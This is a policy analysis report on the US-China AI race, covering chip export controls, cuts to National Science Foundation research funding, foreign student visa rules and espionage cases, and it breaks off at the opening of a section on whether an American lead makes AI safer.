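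China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory should be more severe from 2026. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much memory from smugglers as from Chinese factories in 2028, it would reach only about 11%. By then memory would be less of a problem, but Nvidia's chips would be further ahead of Huawei's.

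Critics fear that the controls gain the United States time now but will make China's chip industry stronger later. Huawei has gained customers. In June, Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) reported that the two companies were set to dominate chip sales for Chinese AI servers. Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that its chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). A large market share is less impressive when buyers can't get enough chips, and Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can. But Epoch AI thinks feedback from Huawei's new customers could improve its chips faster than their specifications suggest.

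Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory chips, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. China would still be far behind, since that is at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but Huawei's output that year would about match the whole world's compute at the end of 2025. The controls could therefore keep the United States ahead of China in compute for the rest of the decade, but they could only delay China in gaining any dangerous ability that needs only a fixed amount of compute.

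The forecast assumes that China will still lack the most advanced chipmaking machines in 2030. The controls on equipment are therefore at least as important as those on chips. Blocking Nvidia's sales while letting SMIC and the memory makers buy better machines would give Huawei a protected market and the means to supply it.

There is strong evidence that the controls have kept a great deal of compute from China, and fairly good evidence that this has delayed some models and limited some services. The evidence doesn't show how many months of the American lead are due to the controls. The next year should provide a better test, because Chinese companies are due to run out of stockpiled memory just as the November rule limits what they can rent. If their models stay only a few months behind through 2027, supporters of the controls will have to explain why such a large chip shortage made so little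 difference.

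## Whether federal research funding sustains the lead

Besides restricting chip exports, the federal government tries to protect the American lead by funding research. Yet in 2026 the White House proposed to more than halve the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the largest federal funder of university research in computing.

### From grants to AI companies

Professors who want money from the National Science Foundation propose a project, outside scientists review it, and the agency funds the proposals it rates highest. Much of a grant pays the salaries of doctoral students and junior researchers. At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), managers choose a problem and hire universities and companies to solve it. The Energy Department funds university scientists and runs national laboratories with some of the world's largest supercomputers.

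The Computing Research Association, which represents university departments and other grant recipients, says in *NSF Budget Cuts Would Put the Future of U.S. Innovation and Security* that NSF funds nearly 80% of fundamental computing research at American institutions. That figure almost certainly excludes what AI companies spend on their own research. But those companies hire people trained at universities, and the 2024 edition of Stanford HAI's annual survey found that 71% of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011.

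Nvidia's CUDA software grew out of federally funded research. In the early 2000s, DARPA and the Energy Department helped pay for Brook, a language for general calculations on graphics chips. Ian Buck worked on Brook as a doctoral student at Stanford. Nvidia hired him in 2004, and he led the development of CUDA.

Reinforcement learning took much longer to prove useful. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a reward when they work, and adjusts itself to earn more. Andrew Barto and his doctoral student Richard Sutton began studying it at the University of Massachusetts in 1979, on a project exploring the ideas of Harry Klopf, an Air Force scientist. They helped develop temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects each prediction using the next one. A chess program can then learn from a bad move as soon as its predicted chance of winning falls, before the game ends. In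 their 1998 textbook, they thanked the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, NSF and the laboratories of the telephone company GTE for their long support.

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Barto and Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for developing the method, and their publicly funded work shows that governments can pay for ideas decades before companies need them. It is weaker evidence that this funding keeps the United States ahead, because Sutton moved to Canada, a London company made some of the method's best-known advances, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used it to train R1.

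### The fight over NSF's budget

Congress has repeatedly refused the deepest cuts. The White House asked for about $3.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2026, and Congress provided $8.75 billion. The next request was almost the same:

| NSF budget | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Enacted for 2025 | 9.06 |
| Enacted for 2026 | 8.75 |
| White House request for 2027 | 3.96 |
| House committee's bill for 2027 | 7.00 |
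| Senate committee's bill for 2027 | About 8.83 |
| Authorised for 2027 by the CHIPS and Science Act | 18.9 |

The last row shows a ceiling that Congress set in 2022 and has never come close to funding. After inflation, NSF's 2026 budget is worth almost exactly what the agency received in 2006, according to *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* by Widder (2026), a career-long advocate for the agency.

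The 2027 request for NSF includes $655.2 million for AI. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, shows that this is about a sixth of NSF's proposed total but less than the agency planned to spend on AI in 2025. NSF expects to fund only 7% of competitive proposals under this budget, down from 18%. The Ecological Society of America (ESA, 2026) warns that the number of researchers, teachers and students NSF supports would fall from over 305,000 in 2025 to about 94,000.

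NSF's computing directorate had about $0.9 billion in 2023, according to Brass (2026), a former director of the agency's theory programme. Brass calls the 2027 budget request a replay of the previous one. In that earlier request, NSF planned to cut the computing directorate's AI spending to $285 million, from $342 million in 2024, and raise the biology directorate's from $20 million to $50 million. The White House seems more interested in using AI for other sciences than in paying universities to improve AI itself.

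Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October without a full-year budget, and a stopgap law kept agencies running at existing levels until 11 December. On 8 December, the House Appropriations Committee released a bill to extend the stopgap, with full-year money only for Congress, military construction and veterans (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). The extension would run to 19 March 2027 and leave NSF's budget to the next Congress. Senate leaders wanted a much larger package, and it was still unclear that day how Congress would avoid a shutdown (Rosenberg, *Johnson Pushes Narrow Funding Plan as Thune Races to Finalize Megabill*, 2026).

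### Money that Congress approved but researchers did not get

NSF's appropriation fell by 3% in 2026, but its research grants fell far more. AIP's *THE WEEK OF OCT 5, 2026* (2026) reports that the agency committed $6.4 billion to research in the year to September, down from $8.3 billion the year before. It made 6,218 awards, compared with 10,937 in 2024.

The drop in the number of awards makes the cut look larger than it is, because NSF has begun paying for most grants up front. Suppose a three-year grant costs $300,000. With $300,000 to spend in the first year, NSF can start three grants if it pays in yearly instalments, but only one if it pays in full. The number of awards should partly recover once the agency has paid off its older grants.

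The fall in dollars is harder to explain away. The *New York Times* reported that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion, or about a fifth of its main research budget, while White House budget officials had estimated in August that it would carry $1.7 billion into the next year. NSF can legally spend its research money over two years but rarely carries over so much. A spokesman said the agency had kept the money for priorities that matched the administration's. According to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a summary of a report in *Nature*, about $1 billion sat in a central account, and an NSF employee said most of it was for "Grand Research Challenges" in fields such as AI and advanced materials. Some of the money may therefore return to AI research, but later and for projects closer to the White House's priorities.

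NSF has also moved money from its older research directorates to the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, which it created in 2022 to turn discoveries into products. Congress gave NSF's research account $7,176.5 million in 2026, the same as in 2024. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that the technology directorate gained $283 million, or 46%, while the six older ones lost $860 million, or 16%. All six, including computing, fell by more than the 5% limit set by Congress. The technology directorate's gain accounts for a third of their loss. Much of the rest went to cross-directorate programmes, running the agency and polar research.

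Mervis, in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*, quotes people who suspect that NSF cut research programs to free up money for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative in its technology directorate. X-Labs would give independent teams $10 million to $50 million a year each under contracts with milestones. NSF has not publicly explained the cuts.

### The Genesis Mission and the July strategy

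The administration's main programme for AI in science is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It will connect the government's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data to AI systems, with the aim of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade. Congress had already provided $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI. By March 2026 the department had signed agreements with 24 organisations, chosen 26 scientific problems and invited researchers to apply for funding.

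The mission had no overall budget until July, when the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced $5 billion for AI in science. He told Congress that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026). Much of the $5 billion therefore looks like money moved from other research. The White House also asked Congress to cut the Energy Department's Office of Science by 13% (APS News, *Science Policy News from AIP*, 2026).

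That same week the White House published a strategy, *Science: A New Golden Age*. According to Chow (2026), in *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists*, White House officials want to move much of the roughly $200 billion federal research budget from universities to individual scientists and new research organisations, with AI as a main focus. A separate proposed rule would give political appointees more say over grants. Kratsios defended the rule by saying that fewer proposals now aim at groundbreaking ideas.

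He may have a point about reviewers. Reinforcement learning was unfashionable in 1979, and it got an early start partly because one Air Force scientist believed in a similar idea. But Barto and Sutton also needed many years of support. A team working to X-Labs milestones, or to an administration's current priorities, would find it hard to spend decades on an idea with no obvious product.

### Comparing Chinese and American spending

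In the strategy, White House officials warn that China has caught up with the United States in research spending. The OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, put Chinese spending at 96% of the American level in 2023 after adjusting for China's lower prices. At market exchange rates, Chinese spending is closer to half the American level. China reported spending about 3.6 trillion yuan ($500 billion) in 2024, while the United States spent roughly $940 billion in 2023.

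The price adjustment makes sense for salaries, since a Chinese laboratory can hire more researchers for the same number of dollars. It makes much less sense for AI, because an imported Nvidia chip costs at least as much in China as in the United States. Both totals are also mostly company spending, so they are a poor measure of what the two governments contribute.

Public budgets are even harder to compare. China's central government planned to spend 398 billion yuan (about $55 billion) on science and technology in 2025, 10% more than the year before. That is little more than a quarter of the American federal figure, but the American figure includes a lot of weapons development, and the Chinese one excludes local governments, which together spend more on science than the central government does.

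Estimates of government spending on AI research alone are old and imprecise. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University estimated in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019) that China spent between $2 billion and $8.4 billion in 2018. That range is too wide to say with confidence which government spends more. The trend in general science budgets is clearer, with Beijing raising its spending while the White House tries to cut.

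### What government research returns

*The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper by Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, provides the best evidence that research cuts damage the economy. Simply comparing spending with growth can mislead, because governments often change their research budgets in response to events that also affect the economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore examined large budget changes at five federal agencies since the Second World War and kept those that had little to do with the state of the economy, such as the increases after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. They then tracked business productivity over the 15 years after each change.

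Researchers found that productivity rose after increases in civilian research, but most of the gain took eight years or more to appear. They found no clear gain from defence research. They first estimated the annual return on civilian research at 150% to 300%, and later revised it to 140% to 210%. A return of 140% means that an extra dollar of research eventually raises business output by $1.40 a year, until the knowledge goes out of date.

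Such returns are possible because the stock of government research is small compared with the economy. Suppose that the stock is worth 7% of a year's output and that increasing it by 1% raises output by 0.12%. The extra research costs 0.07% of a year's output, so the return is:

0.12 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1.7, or 170%

If NSF's research is typical, the $4.8 billion cut that the White House wants in 2027 would eventually cost the country $6.7 billion to $10 billion a year, making it a poor way to save money. But the loss would be only about 0.03% of American output, and the estimate rests on a fairly small number of historical episodes in very different fields. It also measures how much richer research makes the United States, not how far ahead of China the country is in AI.

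Some effects come sooner. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), by Tania Babina and four co-authors, linked grants at 22 universities to researchers' later work and looked at sudden federal cuts in narrow fields. Researchers who lost federal funding published less and founded fewer high-tech companies. They also obtained more private funding, which replaced only part of the loss, and took out more patents. These patents were, on average, less useful to other fields and were more often owned by companies.

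Computing departments may already be moving this way. Deng (2026) reports in *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence* that Peter Stone, who heads the school of computing at the University of Texas at Austin, is looking for more money from companies such as Lockheed Martin and Honda. His work also benefits from the Genesis Mission, which he considers promising. Deng also reports that 55 major research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, after another large fall the year before. Those figures cover all subjects, so the change in computing may have been smaller or larger.

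### Why the frontier may not feel a cut

American companies no longer depend on universities to build frontier models, and they far outspend NSF on AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, more than seven times what NSF is seeking for AI in 2027. Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 is about 300 times the NSF figure, although most of it is for data centres rather than research.

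If NSF lost its entire AI budget today, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would probably still release their next models on schedule. The companies would first notice a shortage of new graduates, but a student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will finish around 2031. By then the companies may need fewer graduates, since AI systems do a growing share of the research.

How much the cuts matter to the lead therefore depends on when one expects the race to be decided. Anthropic expects powerful AI to have arrived by 2028, before most of the gains that Fieldhouse and Mertens measured would appear. Ding expects AI to take decades to change national power, in which case today's grants could matter a great deal. It is odd to call for both more chip controls and more university grants on the grounds that the next two years are decisive, because only the controls could have much effect by then.

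Open publication also limits how much grants can help sustain the American lead, since Chinese developers can read the same papers. American companies benefit more when they hire the students who wrote the papers, as Nvidia did with Buck, or when a professor starts a company nearby. A cut in federal funding would slow AI research everywhere to some extent, and the United States would lose only the part of its advantage that comes from having the researchers in the country. That benefit is probably real, since American companies have been unusually good at hiring such people, but nobody has estimated how many months of lead it provides.

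Universities' past success is also a reason to be cautious about dismissing them. In 1990 almost nobody could have shown that neural networks or reinforcement learning would matter to American power. If today's methods stop improving, better ones may come from a field that companies are ignoring, and the government will have fewer research projects in such fields to draw on.

### Research that companies leave undone

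Companies underfund research when rivals would share the benefits. AI companies have good reasons to stop their models from leaking customers' data or producing embarrassing output, and some publish a good deal of safety research. They have less reason to publish their models' worst failures, or to pay for tests that let outsiders compare those models with competitors' models.

This work receives little public money. NSF and two philanthropic funders started a programme on safe machine learning in 2023, and its first awards totalled about $11 million. The White House wants to raise CAISI's budget by $16 million, to $27 million, in 2027, one of its few proposed increases for AI at a civilian research agency. The money would pay for more tests of American and foreign models, though officials also say it would help American AI dominate the world market.

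University researchers also lack chips. The 2027 request includes $81.5 million for a national academic computing centre in Texas, whose main machine, Horizon, will have about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If they are similar to the B200, they have roughly the computing power of:

4,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 9,100 H100s

Horizon will be about an eighth the size of the H200 purchase that the US government allowed a single Chinese company to make, and scientists in every field will have to share it. It will be large enough to test and modify existing models, but too small to train a frontier model that competes with those of AI companies.

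Researchers who want to study the internal workings of a strong model also need its parameters. The leading American laboratories keep theirs secret, but researchers can download the best Chinese models for free. Without more public computing power or better access to American models, American universities may end up doing much of their open AI research with Chinese models.

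## Whether foreign students strengthen the United States or China

Foreign students do much of the federally funded research in American computing departments. According to the National Science Foundation, students on temporary visas earn more than half of the country's doctorates in computer science. China sends the United States more doctoral students in science and engineering than any other country, so American AI depends partly on people from its main rival. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes how much the industry still relies on Chinese researchers despite growing hostility to China in Silicon Valley. Seven of the 11 researchers Meta named in June 2025 for its new superintelligence laboratory were born in China.

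### The cases for openness and restriction

Supporters of openness to foreign students argue that most foreign doctoral graduates stay and work for American companies or universities. ITIF, a Washington think tank, describes the contest for AI researchers as "largely zero-sum" in *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025), because each Chinese-born researcher who works in America is one fewer for China. The United States may even gain more than China loses, since Chinese laboratories have many good engineers but too few chips for their experiments, and an extra researcher probably achieves less there than in America.

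Supporters of restriction worry about graduates who go home with American training and about what students might pass on while still in the country. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, so a student with no wish to spy could still come under pressure. A Fox News opinion piece, *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), calls for "major reductions in Chinese student visas," arguing that universities offer many opportunities for espionage.

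The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also makes an argument about jobs, which has little to do with China. In *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026), a spokesperson calls the main work programme for foreign graduates "a pipeline for cheap foreign labor". The two arguments for restriction can conflict, because if fewer foreign graduates are allowed to work in the United States, Americans face less competition for jobs, but more of the people American universities have trained will go home.

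### Enrolment in 2025 and 2026

The Institute of International Education (IIE) counts foreign students every year in its *Open Doors* report, and surveys universities each autumn for an early estimate of the next count. IIE's *Open Doors* announcement of November 2026 gives the full count, and UPI's *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026) reports the survey:

| Group | Number in 2025/26 | Change from 2024/25 | Change in autumn 2026 |
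|---|---|---|---|
| All foreign students | 1,146,163 | −3% | −9% |
| New students | 228,123 | −18% | −15% |
| Undergraduates | 356,165 | −0.3% | −3% |
| Graduate students | 423,078 | −13% | −15% |
| Master's students | – | −22% | – |
| Doctoral students | – | +3% | – |
| Graduates and students on OPT | 335,785 | +14% | −6% |
| Students from China | 254,458 | −4% | – |

IIE's total number of foreign students fell by 3% in 2025/26, but that total includes people on Optional Practical Training (OPT), most of whom have already graduated. Without them, the number fell by about 8%. OPT lets foreign students work for a year in a job related to their degree, and for two more years if the degree is in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Large classes from earlier years had moved into OPT, which kept the total from falling further, but by autumn 2026 OPT numbers were falling too.

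The autumn survey covers 809 institutions, so the full count may differ. Among universities that reported a decline, 88% blamed the visa application process and 70% blamed travel restrictions. These are administrators' opinions, but they fit the visa figures. LaChance (2026), in *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump*, reports that the government issued 40,034 student visas to Chinese nationals, 34% fewer than in 2024. The number of Chinese students fell by only 4% because most of them already had visas.

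### Why doctoral numbers matter most

Most master's students take courses for a year or two and then look for a job, while doctoral students spend five or six years on research. Many of the people who later devise new training methods at AI companies began as doctoral students. MacroPolo (2020), a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, found that most foreign AI researchers at American institutions had first come to the country for graduate school. A fall in doctoral enrolment would reduce the supply of people who can do frontier research, whereas a fall in master's enrolment would mainly reduce universities' tuition income and the supply of junior engineers.

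The 3% rise in doctoral students is therefore better news for American AI than the headline total suggests, but it says little about recent recruitment. If a doctorate takes six years, each new class is about a sixth of all doctoral students. Suppose that the number of new students fell by 18%, as it did for foreign students in general. In the first year, total doctoral enrolment would fall by only:

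18% ÷ 6 = 3%

Students who put off graduating because the job market looks uncertain could hide a decline that small, or even turn it into a rise. Fifty-five major research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students, American and foreign combined, in autumn 2026, but they may not see much of the effect for several years.

The 15% fall in graduate students reported in the autumn survey covers master's and doctoral students together, so doctoral numbers may have held steady. More worryingly, the *New York Times* reported a warning from Ted Mitchell, who heads the American Council on Education, that some graduate students who had already started their degrees were not coming back. If many of them are doctoral students, the total could fall much faster than the six-year calculation implies.

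### How many Chinese graduates stay

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 91% of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the United States were still there five years later. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* notes that this five-year stay rate showed no sign of falling in data through 2018.

This is strong evidence about the people it covers because it follows graduates wherever they go to work. But anyone who had been out of university for five years by 2018 had probably started a doctorate before 2010, when China had few places to do frontier AI research. Their choices may not predict those of students who can now apply to DeepSeek or Alibaba.

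In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment traced 100 AI researchers who had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. These were all the researchers who fit that description in MacroPolo's sample of 675 with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

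With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be between 79% and 92%. Even so, only about 2% left each year, during a pandemic, a trade war and a series of prosecutions of Chinese scientists. The result is weaker evidence about new graduates, because many people in the sample already had careers and homes in America by 2019.

The ten who returned to China were unusually influential. Five became professors at leading universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies and two founded companies. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Three years later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which was only a few months behind the best American models. A stay rate counts every researcher equally, so it can understate what China gains from the few who return.

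That is a good argument for trying harder to retain people like Yang but a poor one for refusing them entry, since no visa officer could have told the ten who would leave from the 87 who would stay. Yang already had a degree from Tsinghua University and might have founded an AI company without studying in America.

### Where top researchers train and work

MacroPolo repeated its study with papers from NeurIPS 2022. Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* reports that the share of researchers with a first degree from China rose from 29% to 47%, while the share with an American first degree fell from 20% to 18%. Sheehan and Zhuang report that the share working at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%.

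These numbers look like an exodus, but they mostly reflect growth inside China. Chinese-origin researchers made up 27% of the people in the sample who worked at American institutions in 2019, and 38% in 2022. As a share of the whole sample, that is:

2019: 59% × 27% ≈ 16%

2022: 42% × 38% ≈ 16%

Researchers from China working in the United States therefore made up as large a share of the world's top AI researchers as before. But China was producing many more top researchers, and the additional ones stayed in China. The proportion of Chinese-origin researchers in the sample who worked in the United States fell from more than half in 2019 (16 ÷ 29) to about a third in 2022 (16 ÷ 47).

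According to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, people of American or Chinese origin made up 75% of top researchers at American institutions in 2022, up from 58%. Far more of the most elite researchers (roughly the top 2%) still worked in the United States than in any other country.

MacroPolo's method has some weaknesses. It uses the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for nationality, so it counts a Chinese citizen who went to college in Ohio as American. It also relies on conference papers, so it misses researchers at companies that have stopped publishing, including the leading American laboratories. The 2022 sample comes from a period when the pandemic had made travel between the two countries very difficult, so some of the researchers who stayed in China may have had little choice.

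### DeepSeek's home-grown staff

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025) approaches the question from the Chinese side by examining who built DeepSeek's models. Zegart and Johnston searched OpenAlex, a public research catalogue, for the people who wrote the company's first five papers, and found past employers or universities for 201 of them. More than half, 111, had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had spent time at an American one.

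In June 2026 Zegart and Johnston published an update for the Hoover Institution that added two papers and brought the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers in China. Among the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Zegart and Johnston conclude that America has two problems: it fails to keep researchers it has trained, and China now produces many who never needed American training.

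The study provides good evidence of home-grown talent, but it can't measure how well America retains people, because it only includes researchers who worked on papers for a Chinese company. Suppose that 1,000 Chinese students earn doctorates in the United States, 900 stay, and DeepSeek hires 20 of the 100 who go home. A study of DeepSeek's staff would find that all 20 had returned, although 90% of the graduates had stayed. So Sheehan and Zhuang's 87% and the Hoover study's 70% are compatible.

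The catalogue also seems to have mixed up people who share a name. It links DeepSeek researchers to Pfizer, a children's hospital in Boston and a cancer centre in Texas. Zegart and Johnston say that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moved back and forth between China and the United States, but profiles of Liang describe an education and career in China. Such mistakes would tend to add false foreign experience, so the share of DeepSeek researchers who never left China may be higher than 53.5%.

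Most of DeepSeek's researchers never studied in America, which limits what a ban on Chinese students could achieve.

### Espionage cases

A graduate who returns to China with skills from a doctoral programme has broken no law, and most of that knowledge is in published papers anyway. Theft and spying are crimes, and some foreign students and workers have committed them. Ji Chaoqun came to Chicago on a student visa to study electrical engineering and secretly worked for a Chinese intelligence officer, who wanted background reports on engineers and scientists he might recruit. A jury convicted him in 2022. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI chips and data centres while setting up a business in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026.

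The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 224 publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States from 2000 to early 2023. Nearly half involved hacking, which does not require a visa. Private Chinese citizens were responsible for about 41%, or roughly four cases a year, and not all of them were students. The United States has hosted more than 200,000 Chinese students every year since 2012.

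The true number is certainly higher, since spies try to avoid detection and companies often prefer not to report thefts. A count of cases also doesn't measure the damage each one did. If an insider could pass on the recipe for a frontier model in an hour-long call, as Aschenbrenner believes, one undetected leak might matter more than all 224 known cases. But that danger is mainly at AI companies, since university students rarely have access to such secrets.

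### The China Initiative

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to catch more spies. Prosecutors were supposed to focus on economic espionage, but many of their cases against academics were about undisclosed Chinese grants or jobs. Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 cases in 2021 and found that only 19 included a charge of economic espionage or theft of trade secrets. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted by then. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022. The department ended the initiative the next month.

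*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie of Princeton University and four colleagues, used the addresses on scientific papers to count researchers of Chinese descent who left American institutions. Departures rose from about 900 in 2010 to about 2,600 in 2021, most sharply after 2018. In the paper's survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, 61% had thought about leaving the country.

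The timing suggests that the prosecutions mattered, but the study can't separate their effect from that of the pandemic or better jobs in China, and it covers every field of science, not just AI. The number of researchers who consider leaving is also a weak predictor of how many will leave. RIETI's *China in Transition* cites a *Nature* poll from March 2025 in which about 75% of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States were considering leaving, but a far smaller share has left.

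*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and two co-authors, comes closer to isolating the effect of political tension. It uses the careers of thousands of researchers to compare ethnically Chinese graduate students with other students before and after relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, Chinese students became 16% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who entered became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. More of them went to other English-speaking countries instead. The China Initiative's share of this effect is unknown, since visa delays and hostile speeches came at the same time. The pandemic can't explain the result, because the data end before it began.

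The same pattern appears in the Carnegie and MacroPolo figures. Tension with China has so far done more to discourage people from coming to America than to make those already there leave.

### The visa rules

The main rule aimed at Chinese students is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020 and President Biden kept. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers who have studied at, worked for or received money from an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian research serves the armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt. The State Department has not published a full list of the organisations, so applicants may not know whether the rule covers them. Remco Zwetsloot and two colleagues at Georgetown estimated in 2021 that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year.

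In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio went much further and promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in "critical fields". The administration never did this on a large scale. Within three months Trump promised to admit 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number then in the country. He called a ban insulting and said Chinese students helped smaller American universities, according to hronika.info's *Трамп настаивает на выдаче 600 тысяч виз китайским студентам* (2025).

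The administration's later measures apply to students and workers from every country, and courts have blocked two of them. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* reports that a federal judge ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee. *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (Raymond, 2026) reports that an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling in July 2026. A second judge blocked the fee that September. DHS has also proposed a new fee of $103,265 for H-1B petitions that count towards the annual limit. Universities are exempt from that limit, so the cost would fall mainly on companies.

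In July 2026 DHS also issued a rule that would have admitted most foreign students for no more than four years at a time, instead of for as long as their studies lasted, as before. A doctorate usually takes longer than four years, so most doctoral students would have had to ask the government for permission to finish. Judge Dennis Saylor struck the rule down on 16 November, according to Rahman's *Judge Strikes Down Trump's New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*. He found that DHS was trying to discourage the activity that Congress had wanted to encourage, according to 中国侨网's *特朗普拟限缩国际学生与记者签证期限 联邦法官裁定驳回* (2026).

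The largest pending change is to OPT. In October the Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed charging $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. Universities would have to pay, according to AP's *Trump administration proposes $70,000 fee for int'l students to work in US* (2026). About 58% of the people on OPT in 2025/26 were in their first year after graduating. If universities had paid the fee for all of them, it would have cost:

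335,785 × 0.58 × $70,000 ≈ $13.6 billion

That is about one and a half times the National Science Foundation's budget, so most universities would surely stop recommending students for OPT unless someone else covered the fee. A leading AI company could easily afford $70,000 for a researcher it wanted, but a start-up or a university laboratory often could not. OPT also gives graduates time to find an employer and apply for a longer visa. Without it, many who now stay would have to leave.

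DHS wants the fee partly to protect American workers, a concern that is more reasonable for junior programming jobs than for research. The evidence on whether foreign students take university places from Americans is mixed. The economist George Borjas found in 2004 that foreign students did not push out the typical American graduate student but seemed to displace white American men at elite universities. Kevin Shih found in 2017 that foreign students' tuition helped universities admit more Americans. Neither paper covered OPT or AI, where companies compete fiercely for a small number of top researchers.

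### Screening compared with broad limits

Tighter rules stop more leaks, but each additional leak costs more honest students. Suppose that 10,000 Chinese students apply for doctoral places and that 10 of them would pass on something sensitive. Suppose also that screening catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly refuses 5% of the others:

9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500 honest students refused

Screening would turn away about 62 honest students for each leak it prevented. A complete ban would prevent the remaining two leaks but turn away another 9,490 students, or more than 4,700 per leak. If students stayed at past rates, about nine in ten of those turned away would have made their careers in the United States.

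These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A supporter of a ban could reply that a single leak might be catastrophic. That is conceivable for a frontier laboratory's secrets, but the laboratory can protect them directly by limiting who sees them, which also guards against American employees who might sell them.

Under the "deemed export" rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A chip design company may therefore need a licence before a Chinese employee can work on certain projects. The rule does not cover basic research that universities intend to publish.

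Proclamation 10043 is narrower than a ban, but it is still a blunt way to screen applicants because it relies on which university they previously attended. It can keep out a harmless student from a listed institution and admit a spy from an unlisted one. Officials could make it more precise by also considering what the applicant plans to study and who is paying, and by explaining refusals so that mistakes are easier to find.

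The OPT and H-1B fees are badly suited to stopping Chinese espionage, since they don't distinguish between countries or subjects. In 2025/26, 54% of the people on OPT were Indian and 18% were Chinese. The fees would therefore mostly affect graduates from India, which Washington does not regard as a rival in AI.

They could also harm the American lead sooner than a fall in new students would. New doctoral students will graduate after the period that Amodei and others expect to be decisive. People on OPT have already finished their degrees and could join an American laboratory now.

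## Whether an American lead makes AI safer

Chip controls, research grants and visas can lengthen the American lead, but a longer lead makes AI safer only if someone uses the time well. A developer that is far ahead can stop to test a new model, fix the faults it finds and still release first, while one that is level with its rivals may lose its place if it stops. The safety margin is the part of a lead that a developer could use for testing and safeguards without letting a rival overtake it.

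Anthropic used this argument in its May 2026 paper to support tighter chip controls. If Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The argument depends on three conditions:

- The lead is long enough for useful safety work.
- The leading developer spends it on that work, not on more sales or an even stronger model.
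- Rivals do not catch up in the meantime by stealing the model.

### How much time safety work needs

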